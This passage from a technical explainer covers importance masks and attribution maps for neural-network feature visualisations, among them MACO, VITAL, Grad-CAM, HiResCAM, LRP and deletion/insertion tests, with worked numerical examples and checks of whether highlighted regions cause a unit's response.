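SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a single finished image. Fel and colleagues compare their mask to it, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents MACO again, calls the mask a variant of it. But MACO collects most of its gradients from unfinished versions of the image. In the paper's experiments, the optimisation started from random phases and ran for 256 steps, so the total includes gradients from when the image had hardly any recognisable content.

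This can change the ranking. For example, if the gradient in one area has a strength of 4 for the first 100 steps and 0.5 for the remaining 156, while another area has a steady strength of 1, their totals are 478 and 256. The mask makes the first area almost twice as visible, although the finished image is twice as sensitive to changes in the second.

One reason to include the earlier steps is that a small change to a completed pattern may have little effect on L, so the gradient of the finished image can be low where the optimiser has done its most important work. A total over all steps includes that work, but it also includes areas where the optimiser began a pattern and later abandoned it. One could distinguish the two cases by applying SmoothGrad to the finished image, comparing the result with MACO's mask, and looking more closely at areas that are bright only in the mask.

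The fixed magnitudes also complicate the later steps. Once the phases have settled, changing them no longer increases L on average, but the pixel gradient can still be nonzero. The remaining gradient corresponds to changes that the fixed magnitudes do not allow, and MACO adds it to the mask too.

The size of a pixel's gradient differs from the amount by which the pixel changes. In any Fourier-based synthesis, a pixel with no influence on L may still change considerably. Fel and colleagues describe the mask in both ways. Their main text refers to gradients, while the caption of a supplementary figure refers to the intensity of the changes in pixel space. The gradient is the better guide to what matters to the network, because it leaves out changes that are only side effects.

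#### Crops and other settings

Random crops can give the mask a bias unrelated to the unit. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the image and lies at a random position entirely within it. Every crop then contains the pixel at the centre of the image, but only one in ten contains a pixel at the same height that is a twentieth of the image's width from the left edge. Even if the unit were equally sensitive to both pixels, the central one would accumulate about ten times as much gradient. A mask computed this way needs to be corrected for how often each pixel was covered, or at least compared with a mask that highlights the centre.

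The settings vary between implementations. Fel and colleagues used crops that cover 25 per cent of the image on average, and uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Xplique takes 32 crops per step by default and shrinks them steadily from 50 to 5 per cent of the image size over 256 steps. Its gradients therefore shift from the overall layout to small details, and the mask combines both. *Horama*, a library from the Serre Lab, which is led by a MACO co-author, runs for 1,000 steps by default, with six crops per step of between 20 and 25 per cent.

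Horama returns a mask for ordinary Fourier visualisations as well as for MACO. The gradient total does not depend on fixed magnitudes, so researchers can add it to almost any synthesis procedure that computes pixel gradients. It requires little more than the memory for one running total. But the total has no natural upper limit, so the software needs a threshold for full opacity, and that threshold affects how large the important part appears.

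#### VITAL's version

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues apply the idea to a different objective, which is to make the activations of the synthesised image resemble those of real reference images. The loss measures the mismatch between these activations, and the mask averages the gradients of this loss over the optimisation. Görgün and colleagues do not mention taking absolute values. If their software keeps the signs, pixels whose gradients repeatedly change sign will fade, whereas MACO would highlight them.

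The different objective also changes the meaning of a bright pixel. If zⱼ is an activation of the synthesised image and rⱼ is the reference value it should match, the gradient of the mean squared mismatch over n activations is

∂Loss/∂xᵢ = (2/n) · Σⱼ (zⱼ − rⱼ) · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ

Each term multiplies the remaining mismatch by the activation's sensitivity to the pixel. The mask therefore partly shows which areas were difficult to match. An area that matches the references after a few steps adds almost nothing to the mask from then on, however important it is, while an area that never matches keeps adding to it.

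For class visualisations, this loss does not single out the target logit. It covers several layers, including early ones that respond to colours and textures, so a background typical of the class can also count as important. For neurons inside the network, VITAL first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight the activations by their relevance to the target neuron. This ties the mask more closely to the neuron if the relevance scores are correct.

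Görgün and colleagues use the mask to hide the starting noise that remains in irrelevant areas, and it does so in their ResNet-50 examples. They measured roughly 40 seconds to generate a class image with VITAL and 23 to 28 seconds with MACO. Visualising a neuron inside the network takes two to three minutes with VITAL. Synthesising the image takes up nearly all of this time, and the mask adds little.

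Neither gradient mask measures the effect of removing a region, because a gradient predicts the result of a very small change and removing an ear or an eye is a large one. The masks can still suggest which regions to remove in a test of effect.

### Fitting a mask to the finished image

A third approach leaves the synthesised image unchanged and optimises only the mask. The calculation works for any image, and researchers first developed it for photographs. In lecture slides, Sicre (2023), in *Visual interpretability*, gives a general form:

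m* = argmax f(x ⊙ n(up(m)))_c + λR(m)

The mask m can be a coarse grid. The operation up enlarges it to the size of the image, n rescales its values, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel of the image x by the mask value at the same place. The function f(·)_c gives the score for class c, and the regulariser R(m) rewards a property such as a small visible area. Gradient ascent computes how the score depends on each mask value and adjusts the mask until the total stops rising.

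This method also enlarges a coarse grid, but the grid does not cause the misplacement seen in activation overlays, because each mask value dims the pixels directly beneath it and the optimisation measures the effect of dimming those pixels. The method therefore does not depend on a position in a deep layer matching a place in the image, although a coarse mask may be imprecise at the edges.

Multiplying by a mask value of zero turns a pixel black, which brings back the problem of a fixed background. If the unit responds to darkness, hiding part of the image could strengthen the response. With one free value per pixel, the mask could also darken selected pixels to form outlines that the image does not contain. Sicre compares the procedure to the search for adversarial examples, because it runs a separate optimisation for each image. Coarse or smooth masks make such outlines harder to form.

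#### Masks with a fixed area

Another difficulty is that the size of the mask depends on the weight λ, even when the network and image stay the same. Suppose the best possible masks covering 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of an image give responses of 6, 9, 11 and 12. With a penalty of 0.1 for each percentage point of visible area, the totals are 5.5, 8, 9 and 8, so the 20 per cent mask scores highest. With a penalty of 0.3, the totals are 4.5, 6, 5 and 0, so the 10 per cent mask scores highest.

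Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this by fixing the visible area in advance. For a share a of the image, their method looks for the smooth mask of that area that produces the strongest response:

m_a = argmax L(m ⊗ x), where the mean of m is a

The symbol ⊗ stands for an operation that blurs the hidden pixels instead of blackening them. The method enforces the area by sorting the mask values and penalising any difference from a template of zeros and ones. For a mask of ten pixels with an area of 30 per cent, the template is seven zeros followed by three ones. This penalty fixes the area and also discourages intermediate values, which are difficult to interpret in an alpha channel.

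Repeating the search for several areas shows how the response grows with the visible share of the image. One can then report the smallest area that reaches a chosen response. In the invented example, 10 per cent of the image is enough to reach three quarters of the maximum response of 12. The threshold is still a choice, but unlike λ it has a clear meaning.

Fong and colleagues designed their masks for natural images. The same calculation can run on a synthesised image, but blurring may work differently there. Blurring removes fine texture but largely preserves an area's average colour. If a unit responds to a large green surface, blurring the surface changes little, so the mask may leave it out even though its colour drives the response. Repeating the search with random noise instead of blur in the hidden areas would reveal such cases.

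A mask of this kind shows that the visible part is enough for a strong response, but not that the response needs it. Suppose a synthesised dog's head gives a response of 10 with both eyes, 9 with either eye alone and 1 with neither. A small mask will keep only one eye, because the second adds little. But removing that eye from the full image lowers the response only from 10 to 9. An alpha channel is less prone to this problem, because the optimiser is unlikely to draw a second eye if the penalty for the extra opacity outweighs the extra response.

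#### Features shared between classes

Leap Labs, which develops interpretability software, uses masks for a different purpose. It calls a synthesised image for a class a prototype, and its feature isolation method marks which features in the prototype the class shares with other classes. When a network relies on the same features for more than one class, the company calls this entanglement.

In a prototype for "hartebeest", feature isolation for "impala" might mark the brown flank because it also suggests an impala. A viewer could easily mistake the flank for the most characteristic part of a hartebeest. The unmarked areas are not necessarily characteristic of the hartebeest either, since some may have no effect on any class.

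The description "shared features" does not specify how to calculate the mask. One possible method finds the part of the prototype that is enough to raise the impala score. Another finds the part whose removal lowers that score. These methods can give different regions, as the example with the dog's eyes shows. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, how the tool limits the area, and whether it checks that the marked part supports the hartebeest score at all. Without these details, a user cannot tell what the mask means.

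Unlike the masks of Fong and colleagues, feature isolation includes rival classes in the calculation, which a test of discrimination requires. But a feature shared by two classes may still favour one of them, as the brown flank did in the earlier numerical example, so researchers should report the change in both logits alongside the mask.

### Using an importance map to steer the synthesis

An importance map can also guide the synthesis itself. In *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues address the irrelevant backgrounds and repeated objects in ordinary class visualisations. Their method, which needs no training photographs, uses a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most for the class score, to concentrate the synthesis on features that distinguish the class. It also restricts each image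 to a single object.

Görgün and colleagues did something similar by adding relevance scores to VITAL's class visualisations. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the ordinary VITAL image shows the whole mushroom. With relevance scores, the image shows mainly the cap and the colour associated with the spores. They see a trade-off, because people find a whole object easier to understand, while the reduced image should be closer to what the network uses. However, the stem disappeared because the attribution method gave it little relevance. Testing whether the network ignores stems would require adding or removing a stem and measuring the logit.

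If an importance map guided the optimiser towards one region of an image, computing the map again on the finished image will probably highlight the same region. This agreement isn't evidence that the map is faithful, because the synthesis procedure produced it. A fair check should use a method that played no part in the synthesis, or directly measure the response after the region is removed.

The table compares the methods. "Enough" means that the visible part alone produces a strong response. Whether a part is enough always depends on what fills the hidden areas.

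| Method | What the optimisation changes | Extra cost | Main free settings | Claim the mask can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha channel | Colours and opacity together | One more value per pixel, and a new synthesis | Backgrounds, form of the opacity penalty | Effect: the visible part is enough on random backgrounds |
| MACO's gradient total | Phases of the waves | Very little | Steps, noise, crops, scaling of the mask | None by itself; suggests regions for a test of effect |
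| VITAL's gradient average | The image, to match reference images | Very little | Reference images, layers and their weights, scaling of the mask | None by itself; suggests regions for a test of effect |
| Fixed-area mask | The mask only | A separate optimisation for each area | Areas, smoothness, replacement for hidden pixels | Effect: the visible part is enough |
| Feature isolation | A mask on a class prototype | Further computation after the synthesis | Rival classes, replacement for hidden pixels, size of the mask | Effect on a rival's score; discrimination only if both logits are compared |
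| Saliency-driven class impressions | The image, guided by a saliency map | Saliency maps during the synthesis | Saliency method, strength of its influence | None without an independent test |

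## How do these maps differ from Grad-CAM and other attribution methods?

Attribution methods usually explain a photograph rather than a synthesised image. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used, produces a smooth heatmap that a viewer could easily mistake for an activation overlay. Grad-CAM and the overlay both enlarge a coarse grid from a convolutional layer, so they can put a highlighted patch in the wrong place. Before the enlargement, Grad-CAM weights each channel by its estimated influence on the output, while the overlay shows a channel's activity unweighted.

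### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for networks with a particular ending. After its last convolutional layer, such a network averages each channel over all positions (global average pooling) and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the averages. For one class, with the bias left out, the logit is

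S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

where Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, Z is the number of positions, and wₖ is the weight that links channel k to the class. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can also add up the channels at each position first:

S = Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. Its values add up to the logit, so each value is one position's contribution to it. Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph gives a different map for each class. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below it.

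Many networks lack the final layers that class activation mapping needs. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, add a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrain the networks, which usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They then drew a box around the largest region of each map that exceeded 20 per cent of the map's maximum. In 57 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs, at least one of their best network's top five predictions had both the right class and an accurate box, although the training data contained no boxes. This shows that the maps often fall on the object, but it does not test whether the pixels under the bright area caused the score.

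### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights wₖ with gradients, which removed the need to rebuild and retrain the network. The procedure is:

1. Pass the image through the network and record the activation maps Aₖ of a convolutional layer, normally the last one.
2. Choose an output y, such as the logit of one class, and use backpropagation to compute how y responds to a small change in each activation.
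3. Average these gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: G(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))
5. Normalise G and upsample it to the size of the image.

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ is also wₖ/Z and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU. In other networks, αₖ is an approximation, because it treats the layers between the feature map and the output as linear. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

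The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the positions that support the chosen class. Negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects less accurately without the ReLU. They also reversed the sign of the gradients to map the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" checked Grad-CAM against direct interventions by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and each method's maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that works at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of the three, but it was well below 1, which would be a perfect match.

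### What the weights change

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 activation map. A class logit has no activation map of its own, so an unweighted overlay for a class would have to add up the channels. The table compares this sum with Grad-CAM when the weights are α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 1.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Summed activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
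| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The summed activation peaks at the top left and Grad-CAM at the bottom right. If the network ends in global average pooling and has no bias, the logit is 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. Switching off channel 1 would lower the logit by only 0.4, even though that channel has the strongest activation in the layer.

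The two kinds of map usually also explain different images. An overlay is placed on an image synthesised for the unit, while Grad-CAM takes an image from another source and estimates which positions in it supported a particular output. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise write that synthesised images describe a model overall rather than its prediction for a specific input.

One of their experiments shows why someone might want the second kind of answer. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM maps for individual photographs marked faces and hairstyles. A count of the training pictures showed that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on test photographs rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

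### Active does not mean used

The ear-detecting neuron in VITAL is a real case of the pattern in the 2 × 2 example, because the background channel was active but had no relevance to the neuron. Görgün and colleagues suggest that this happens because animals often stand on grass in training photographs. Channels that respond to grass are therefore active in many pictures of birds, although grass should not matter to a neuron that detects beaks.

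They measured relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. LRP starts with the value of the chosen output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the underlying principle conservation, meaning that the relevances in each layer add up to the original score.

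*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives one common rule for the division:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j (its activation times the connecting weight), zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, and ε is a small constant. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. With ε = 0, the two inputs get 8 × 3/2 = 12 and 8 × (−1)/2 = −4, which add up to 8. With ε = 1, they get 8 and about −2.7. The constant prevents extreme values when the contributions nearly cancel, but some of the relevance disappears.

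Under this formula, a highly active channel can also have little or no relevance, because zᵢⱼ is close to zero whenever the connecting weight is. Without VITAL's relevance weighting, the optimiser could therefore reproduce the grass along with the beak.

The ear example comes from a natural image. The same mistake can't occur on any image when the overlay shows the target's own channel, because that map records the response itself. But an overlay for a logit has to use other channels.

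### Averaging the gradients

LRP can continue down to the pixels, so it does not need upsampling. But Draelos and Carin (2020) argue in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that such pixel-level maps are too noisy to distinguish between classes in practice. They prefer the maps of a convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does, but they object to its third step, which gives each channel a single weight at all positions.

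Take a single channel with an activation of 4 at the top left, 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the gradients are −1 at the top left, 3 at the bottom right, and 1 at each of the other two positions. Their average is 1, so Grad-CAM leaves the map unchanged, with its peak at the top left. But the negative gradient means that activity at the top left lowers the score. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead:

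H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

This gives −4 at the top left and 6 at the bottom right.

For a network that ends in one fully connected layer, these products are exactly the terms the network adds up to compute the logit. Draelos and Carin therefore prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer of such a network, highlights only locations the network used. The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, so the gradient of a logit is the same at every position in the last convolutional layer, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps there.

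The "locations" in the proof are positions in the activation map. Draelos and Carin consider upsampling acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but the misplaced patches measured in prototype classifiers arise at this step. HiResCAM corrects the values in the grid but does not identify which pixels produced them.

Comparing the methods on photographs required modifying a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they no longer ended in pooling. The average distance between a map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and network, and was always 0 for HiResCAM. The zero follows from defining the locations used by the same products that HiResCAM computes, so it isn't an experimental finding. The Grad-CAM distances do show that averaging has a measurable effect.

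Grad-CAM nevertheless did better on appearance. Crowdworkers judged its highlights larger and more focused on the object for most classes. In the modified ResNet, its maps overlapped more with the objects' outlines, scoring an average of 31.8 per cent against 29.1. Draelos and Carin reject using this overlap to test explanations, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map should then highlight the tracks.

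The objection to averaging is stronger when the target is a single neuron inside the network, as it often is in feature visualisation. The neuron depends only on the positions of an earlier activation map that are in its receptive field, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map and uses that average as the weight at every position, so it can highlight activity that cannot affect the neuron. HiResCAM assigns zero to positions outside the receptive field. This follows from the formulas, although Draelos and Carin tested only class scores.

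### Comparing two classes

Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM class-discriminative, meaning that the map for "cat" falls on the cat and not on the dog beside it. This is a weaker property than showing which regions raise one class's score relative to another's. Each Grad-CAM map takes only one logit into account, so if a brown flank raises the logits of both "hartebeest" and "impala", the maps for both classes can highlight it.

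The remedy is to use the margin between the two logits as the output y, as Visser and colleagues do:

y = z_a − z_b

Because gradients are linear, each Grad-CAM weight for the margin is the weight for class a minus the weight for class b. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the rival's weights are 0 for channel 1 and 0.95 for channel 2. The rival's map is then 0 at the top left and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 at the bottom right. The map for the margin is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 at the top left and 3 − 2.85 = 0.15 at the bottom right. The peak moves back to the top left because the bottom right, which accounts for most of the target's logit, supports the rival almost as much.

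*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives a geometric reason for this. In a classifier with a linear last layer, each logit is the dot product of a class's weight vector and the network's final representation of the input. The choice between two classes therefore depends on a single direction, the difference between their weight vectors. Changing the representation at right angles to that direction leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged, even if it raises both.

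The subtraction has to come before normalisation. If both maps in the example were first scaled to a maximum of 1, the target's values would be 0.13 and 1 and the rival's 0 and 1. Subtracting them would give zero at the bottom right, although that region slightly favours the target. The ReLU also loses information, because it sets negative values to zero and so removes the regions that favour the rival. Visser and colleagues keep the sign, and they average the results over many images both with and without it. A concept that favours one class in half the images and the other class in the rest has a signed average near zero but a large unsigned average.

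Other contrastive methods keep Grad-CAM's procedure and change the gradients. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) computes gradients for the question "Why P, rather than Q?", averages them over positions and uses them as channel weights in the usual way. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that starts from the softmax probability instead of the logit, which produces a weighted contrast with all the other classes at once. For the logarithm of the target's probability p_T, the gradient is

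∂ log p_T = ∂z_T − Σ_c p_c · ∂z_c

where the sum runs over all classes, so likely rivals count for more than unlikely ones. This works well for an uncertain photograph. In a synthesised image that the network classifies with near certainty, p_T is almost 1 and every other probability almost 0, so the two terms nearly cancel. Normalisation would then magnify whatever tiny gradient remained, and the margin between two named classes is the safer target.

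### Grad-CAM on a synthesised image

Grad-CAM does not require a photograph, and Selvaraju and colleagues note that y can be any differentiable activation, so one can run it on a feature visualisation. If y is the sum of all the activations in one channel, and Grad-CAM is computed at that channel's own layer, the result is the activation overlay, provided that none of the activations are negative. This is because raising any activation in the channel by 1 raises y by 1, while the other channels have no effect. The channel therefore gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0, which leaves the channel's activation map. If y is a single neuron's activation, Grad-CAM still gives the map of the whole channel, because it averages the gradients over the channel, while HiResCAM gives only the neuron's own cell.

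Grad-CAM differs from an overlay when the target lies in a later layer than the activation maps. It then combines channels according to their estimated influence on the target, which an overlay cannot do. For a synthesised class image, however, the optimiser has already removed much of what would lower the logit, so the Grad-CAM map may be positive nearly everywhere. Normalisation then exaggerates small differences, as it does in an overlay.

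The experiments with CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM described above all used natural images. Selvaraju and colleagues came closest to using a synthesised image when they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly, although the network gave both classes a probability of almost zero. The researchers count this as a sign of robustness. It also means a clear map can accompany a negligible score, so the score should appear next to the map.

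*Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that falls between the two families. It builds a mask for a photograph from a weighted sum of activation maps, but finds the weights by optimisation instead of computing them from the gradients. The mask must preserve the photograph's activations in a deep layer while marking as little of the image as possible. This step doesn't use an output class, and in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant the mask marked both animals. Du and colleagues then added a term that raises the probability of one class and lowers the others, so the mask concentrates on the chosen animal.

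### Feature Accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) brings synthesis and attribution together in one picture. The optimiser starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever the unit responds to in it:

x* = argmax L(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Here τ applies the same random crop and noise to both images, and h gives the activations of an early layer. The penalty keeps these activations for the new image close to those for the photograph. A penalty on pixel differences left faint patterns all over the new image, and a penalty on differences in a late layer let the optimiser draw new objects into it.

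The changes show what the unit responds to, but they don't reliably show where the unit detected it in the photograph. The optimiser has nothing to change if the photograph already shows the feature perfectly, and it may add the feature if it is absent. For a photograph of an iguana, "school bus" was one of the most suppressed classes, yet the optimiser changed the picture substantially when given that target. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected bus-like features in the original iguana.

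The method therefore adds a transparency mask made from an attribution map. To prevent weak evidence from looking strong, it scales the map against values from many natural images. Regions below a lower percentile of those values are transparent, regions above an upper percentile are fully visible, and regions in between are partly visible. If the two percentiles are 2 and 6, a region with a value of 3 gets an opacity of 0.25. A photograph without the feature can then be hidden entirely. The masks came from Grad-CAM for images that the network had misclassified, and from the channel's own activation map for channels inside the network, so both families of methods supplied the same kind of mask.

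In one of the misclassified images, the network mistook a barber's shop for a truck. The accentuated version suggests that it confused a wrinkled curtain with the side of the vehicle. A heatmap alone could have highlighted the curtain but would not have shown what it resembled.

The first of two experiments tested whether the network processes accentuated images like photographs. It used 1,751 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes and correlated the images' activations at each layer. With a suitable λ, accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another, while ordinary feature visualisations correlated much less in most layers. With λ = 0, the accentuated images became more like ordinary visualisations.

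In the second experiment, which covered 50 units, participants saw a natural image that strongly activated a unit and chose which of two similar images would also activate it. Those without an explanation were right 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance. Those who saw the photograph that activated the unit most strongly scored 55.9 per cent, and those who saw an accentuated image scored 58.4 per cent. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but it lists standard errors of about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the last two scores. The experiment's description mentions no masks, so the result concerns the exaggerated content and not the highlighting.

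## Does the highlighted region cause the response?

Grad-CAM and MACO's mask rely on gradients, so neither measures what happens when a highlighted region is removed. Testing whether the region causes the response requires removing it and measuring the unit again. Bau traces such tests to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 slid a small grey square over photographs and recorded how much the class score fell at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended strongly on the dog's face, while covering most other parts of a picture often had little effect.

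The same test works on a synthesised image, but the result is harder to interpret. The optimiser stops near a peak of the response, so almost any damage to the image will lower it. The test is evidence that the highlighted region causes the response only if damaging that region lowers the response more than equal damage elsewhere does.

### Removing a region, and keeping only that region

A removal test asks whether the response needs the region, and a keep-only test asks whether the region is enough to produce it. Both use the same ingredients:

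1. Choose a share of the image, such as a fifth, and mark that share of the pixels with the highest values in the importance map. The mask m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the others.
2. Choose a fill b, an image of the same size that supplies the replacement pixels.
3. Build the two test images: x_removed = (1 − m) · x + m · b and x_kept = m · x + (1 − m) · b
4. Pass both through the network, along with the original and the fill on its own, and record the response L for each.
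5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random regions of the same area and a similar shape.
6. Repeat everything with other fills, and with images synthesised for the same unit from other random starts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's response to the intact image is 10. It falls to 3 when the marked fifth is removed, and to 8 on average when random fifths are removed. The marked region accounts for a fall of 7, but 2 of that is what any fifth would have cost. The extra fall is

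(10 − 3) − (10 − 8) = 5

Now suppose the marked fifth alone gives a response of 6, while random fifths alone give 1 on average. The marked region produces more than half of the full response by itself, and again exceeds the random average by 5. A region can also pass only one of the tests. If the neuron responds only when a snout and an ear are both present, removing the snout may reduce the response to almost nothing, even though the snout alone does not excite the neuron.

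The response to the fill alone is the baseline. If plain grey gives a response of 3, and removing the marked fifth of the image lowers the response to 3, the removal has eliminated everything the image added. The baseline matters most for logits, which have no natural zero.

No fill is neutral for every unit, and each has its own typical failure:

| Fill | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
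| One colour, such as grey or black | All content | Adds sharp edges and a new shape; the unit may respond to that colour |
| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail | Leaves the average colour and large shapes in place |
| Noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image | Recognisable patterns | May still contain texture that excites the unit |
| Part of an image synthesised for another unit | The original content | The new content may excite or suppress the target |

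The last two fills suit synthesised images better than they suit photographs, because the replaced area keeps the look of its surroundings. A conclusion that holds for several of these fills is much safer than one that depends on using a grey fill.

### Random regions of the right shape

The random regions have to match the marked region in shape as well as area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased parts of bird photographs, chosen without using the network, and trained new classifiers on the results. With half of each picture erased, the classifiers reached 71.0 per cent accuracy when the erased parts were scattered single pixels and 28.2 per cent when they were one rectangle. If a map marks one compact patch and the controls are scattered pixels, erasing the patch can therefore lower accuracy more because of its shape alone.

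An easy way to get matching controls is to shift the mask by a random distance, wrapping it around the edges of the image, and sometimes to mirror it. This keeps the area exactly the same and the shape nearly the same. When the mask covers a fifth of the image, the controls overlap the marked region by 20 per cent on average, so they include a little of its effect and the extra fall in response is slightly too small.

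The spread of the controls matters as well as their average. An average of 8 could come from random regions that all leave a response between 7 and 9, or from regions that leave anything between 2 and 10. In the second case, a response of 3 after removing the marked region is not unusual. If two of 99 random regions leave a response of 3 or less, the chance that a randomly placed region lowers the response at least as much as the marked one is about (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 3 per cent.

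The test should also include a control region of the same size in the middle of the image. Neurons are most sensitive near the centre of their receptive fields, and random crops can also pull a gradient mask towards the centre. A map that highlights the middle of every image would beat randomly placed regions without containing any information about the particular image.

### MACO's ablation

Fel and colleagues published a measurement on synthesised images that resembles a keep-only test. It comes from an ablation on class visualisations of FlexiViT, a vision transformer, in which they removed parts of the visualisation method one after another to see what each contributes. The average logit was 5.12 with the transparency mask and 5.05 without it. It rose to 8.18 when they also left out the random crops, and to 11.7 when they left out the noise as well.

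The masked picture corresponds to x_kept, with a soft mask instead of a hard one. Fading out the supposedly unimportant pixels raised the logit slightly, by 0.07. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the mask hides, but the ablation lists neither the hidden area nor the logit under a random mask, so the published figures can't settle it. If the mask hides 70 per cent of the picture and random masks of the same kind bring the logit down to 2, the result strongly supports the claim that the highlighted region causes the response. If it hides 5 per cent, a random mask would probably leave the logit near 5 as well.

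The ablation also never removes the visible part to see whether the logit falls sharply. It covers a single network and reports no spread for a difference that is much smaller than the changes caused by the crops and the noise. Fel and colleagues conclude only that the mask has no significant effect on any of their scores and is mainly a post-processing step. Their other two scores measure how closely the visualisations resemble photographs, so they don't test whether the highlighted region causes the response. Shifting each mask to random positions and measuring the logit again would provide the missing control and require a few more passes through the network.

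### Deletion and insertion curves

The result of a test that removes one fixed share depends on the share chosen. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) replaced the single removal with a curve in *RISE*, the paper that also proposed their attribution method of the same name.

To compute the deletion score, one removes the pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step until nothing is left. If hₖ is the probability after k of n steps, the score is the area under the curve:

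D = (1/n) · (h₀/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2)

A good map ranks the pixels that matter first, so the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose each of five steps removes a fifth of the image, and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0 and 0. The deletion score, which is that area, is 0.18. If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, its score is 0.49.

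The insertion score reverses the deletion process by starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the most important pixels first. The score is the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Each point on this curve is a keep-only test, just as each point on the deletion curve is a removal test.

Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred background because, on a plain one, the restored pixels can have sharp edges that form a misleading outline. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon to the classifier. When deleting pixels, they used a constant value instead, because blurring small areas hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

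On ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, their method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. The comparison includes no random order, so the sizes of these scores are hard to judge. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random order for insertion, tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In three of its four sets of scores, the random order did better than occlusion, which slides a square over the image. In the first set, the random order scored 0.233, occlusion 0.154 and RISE 0.546.

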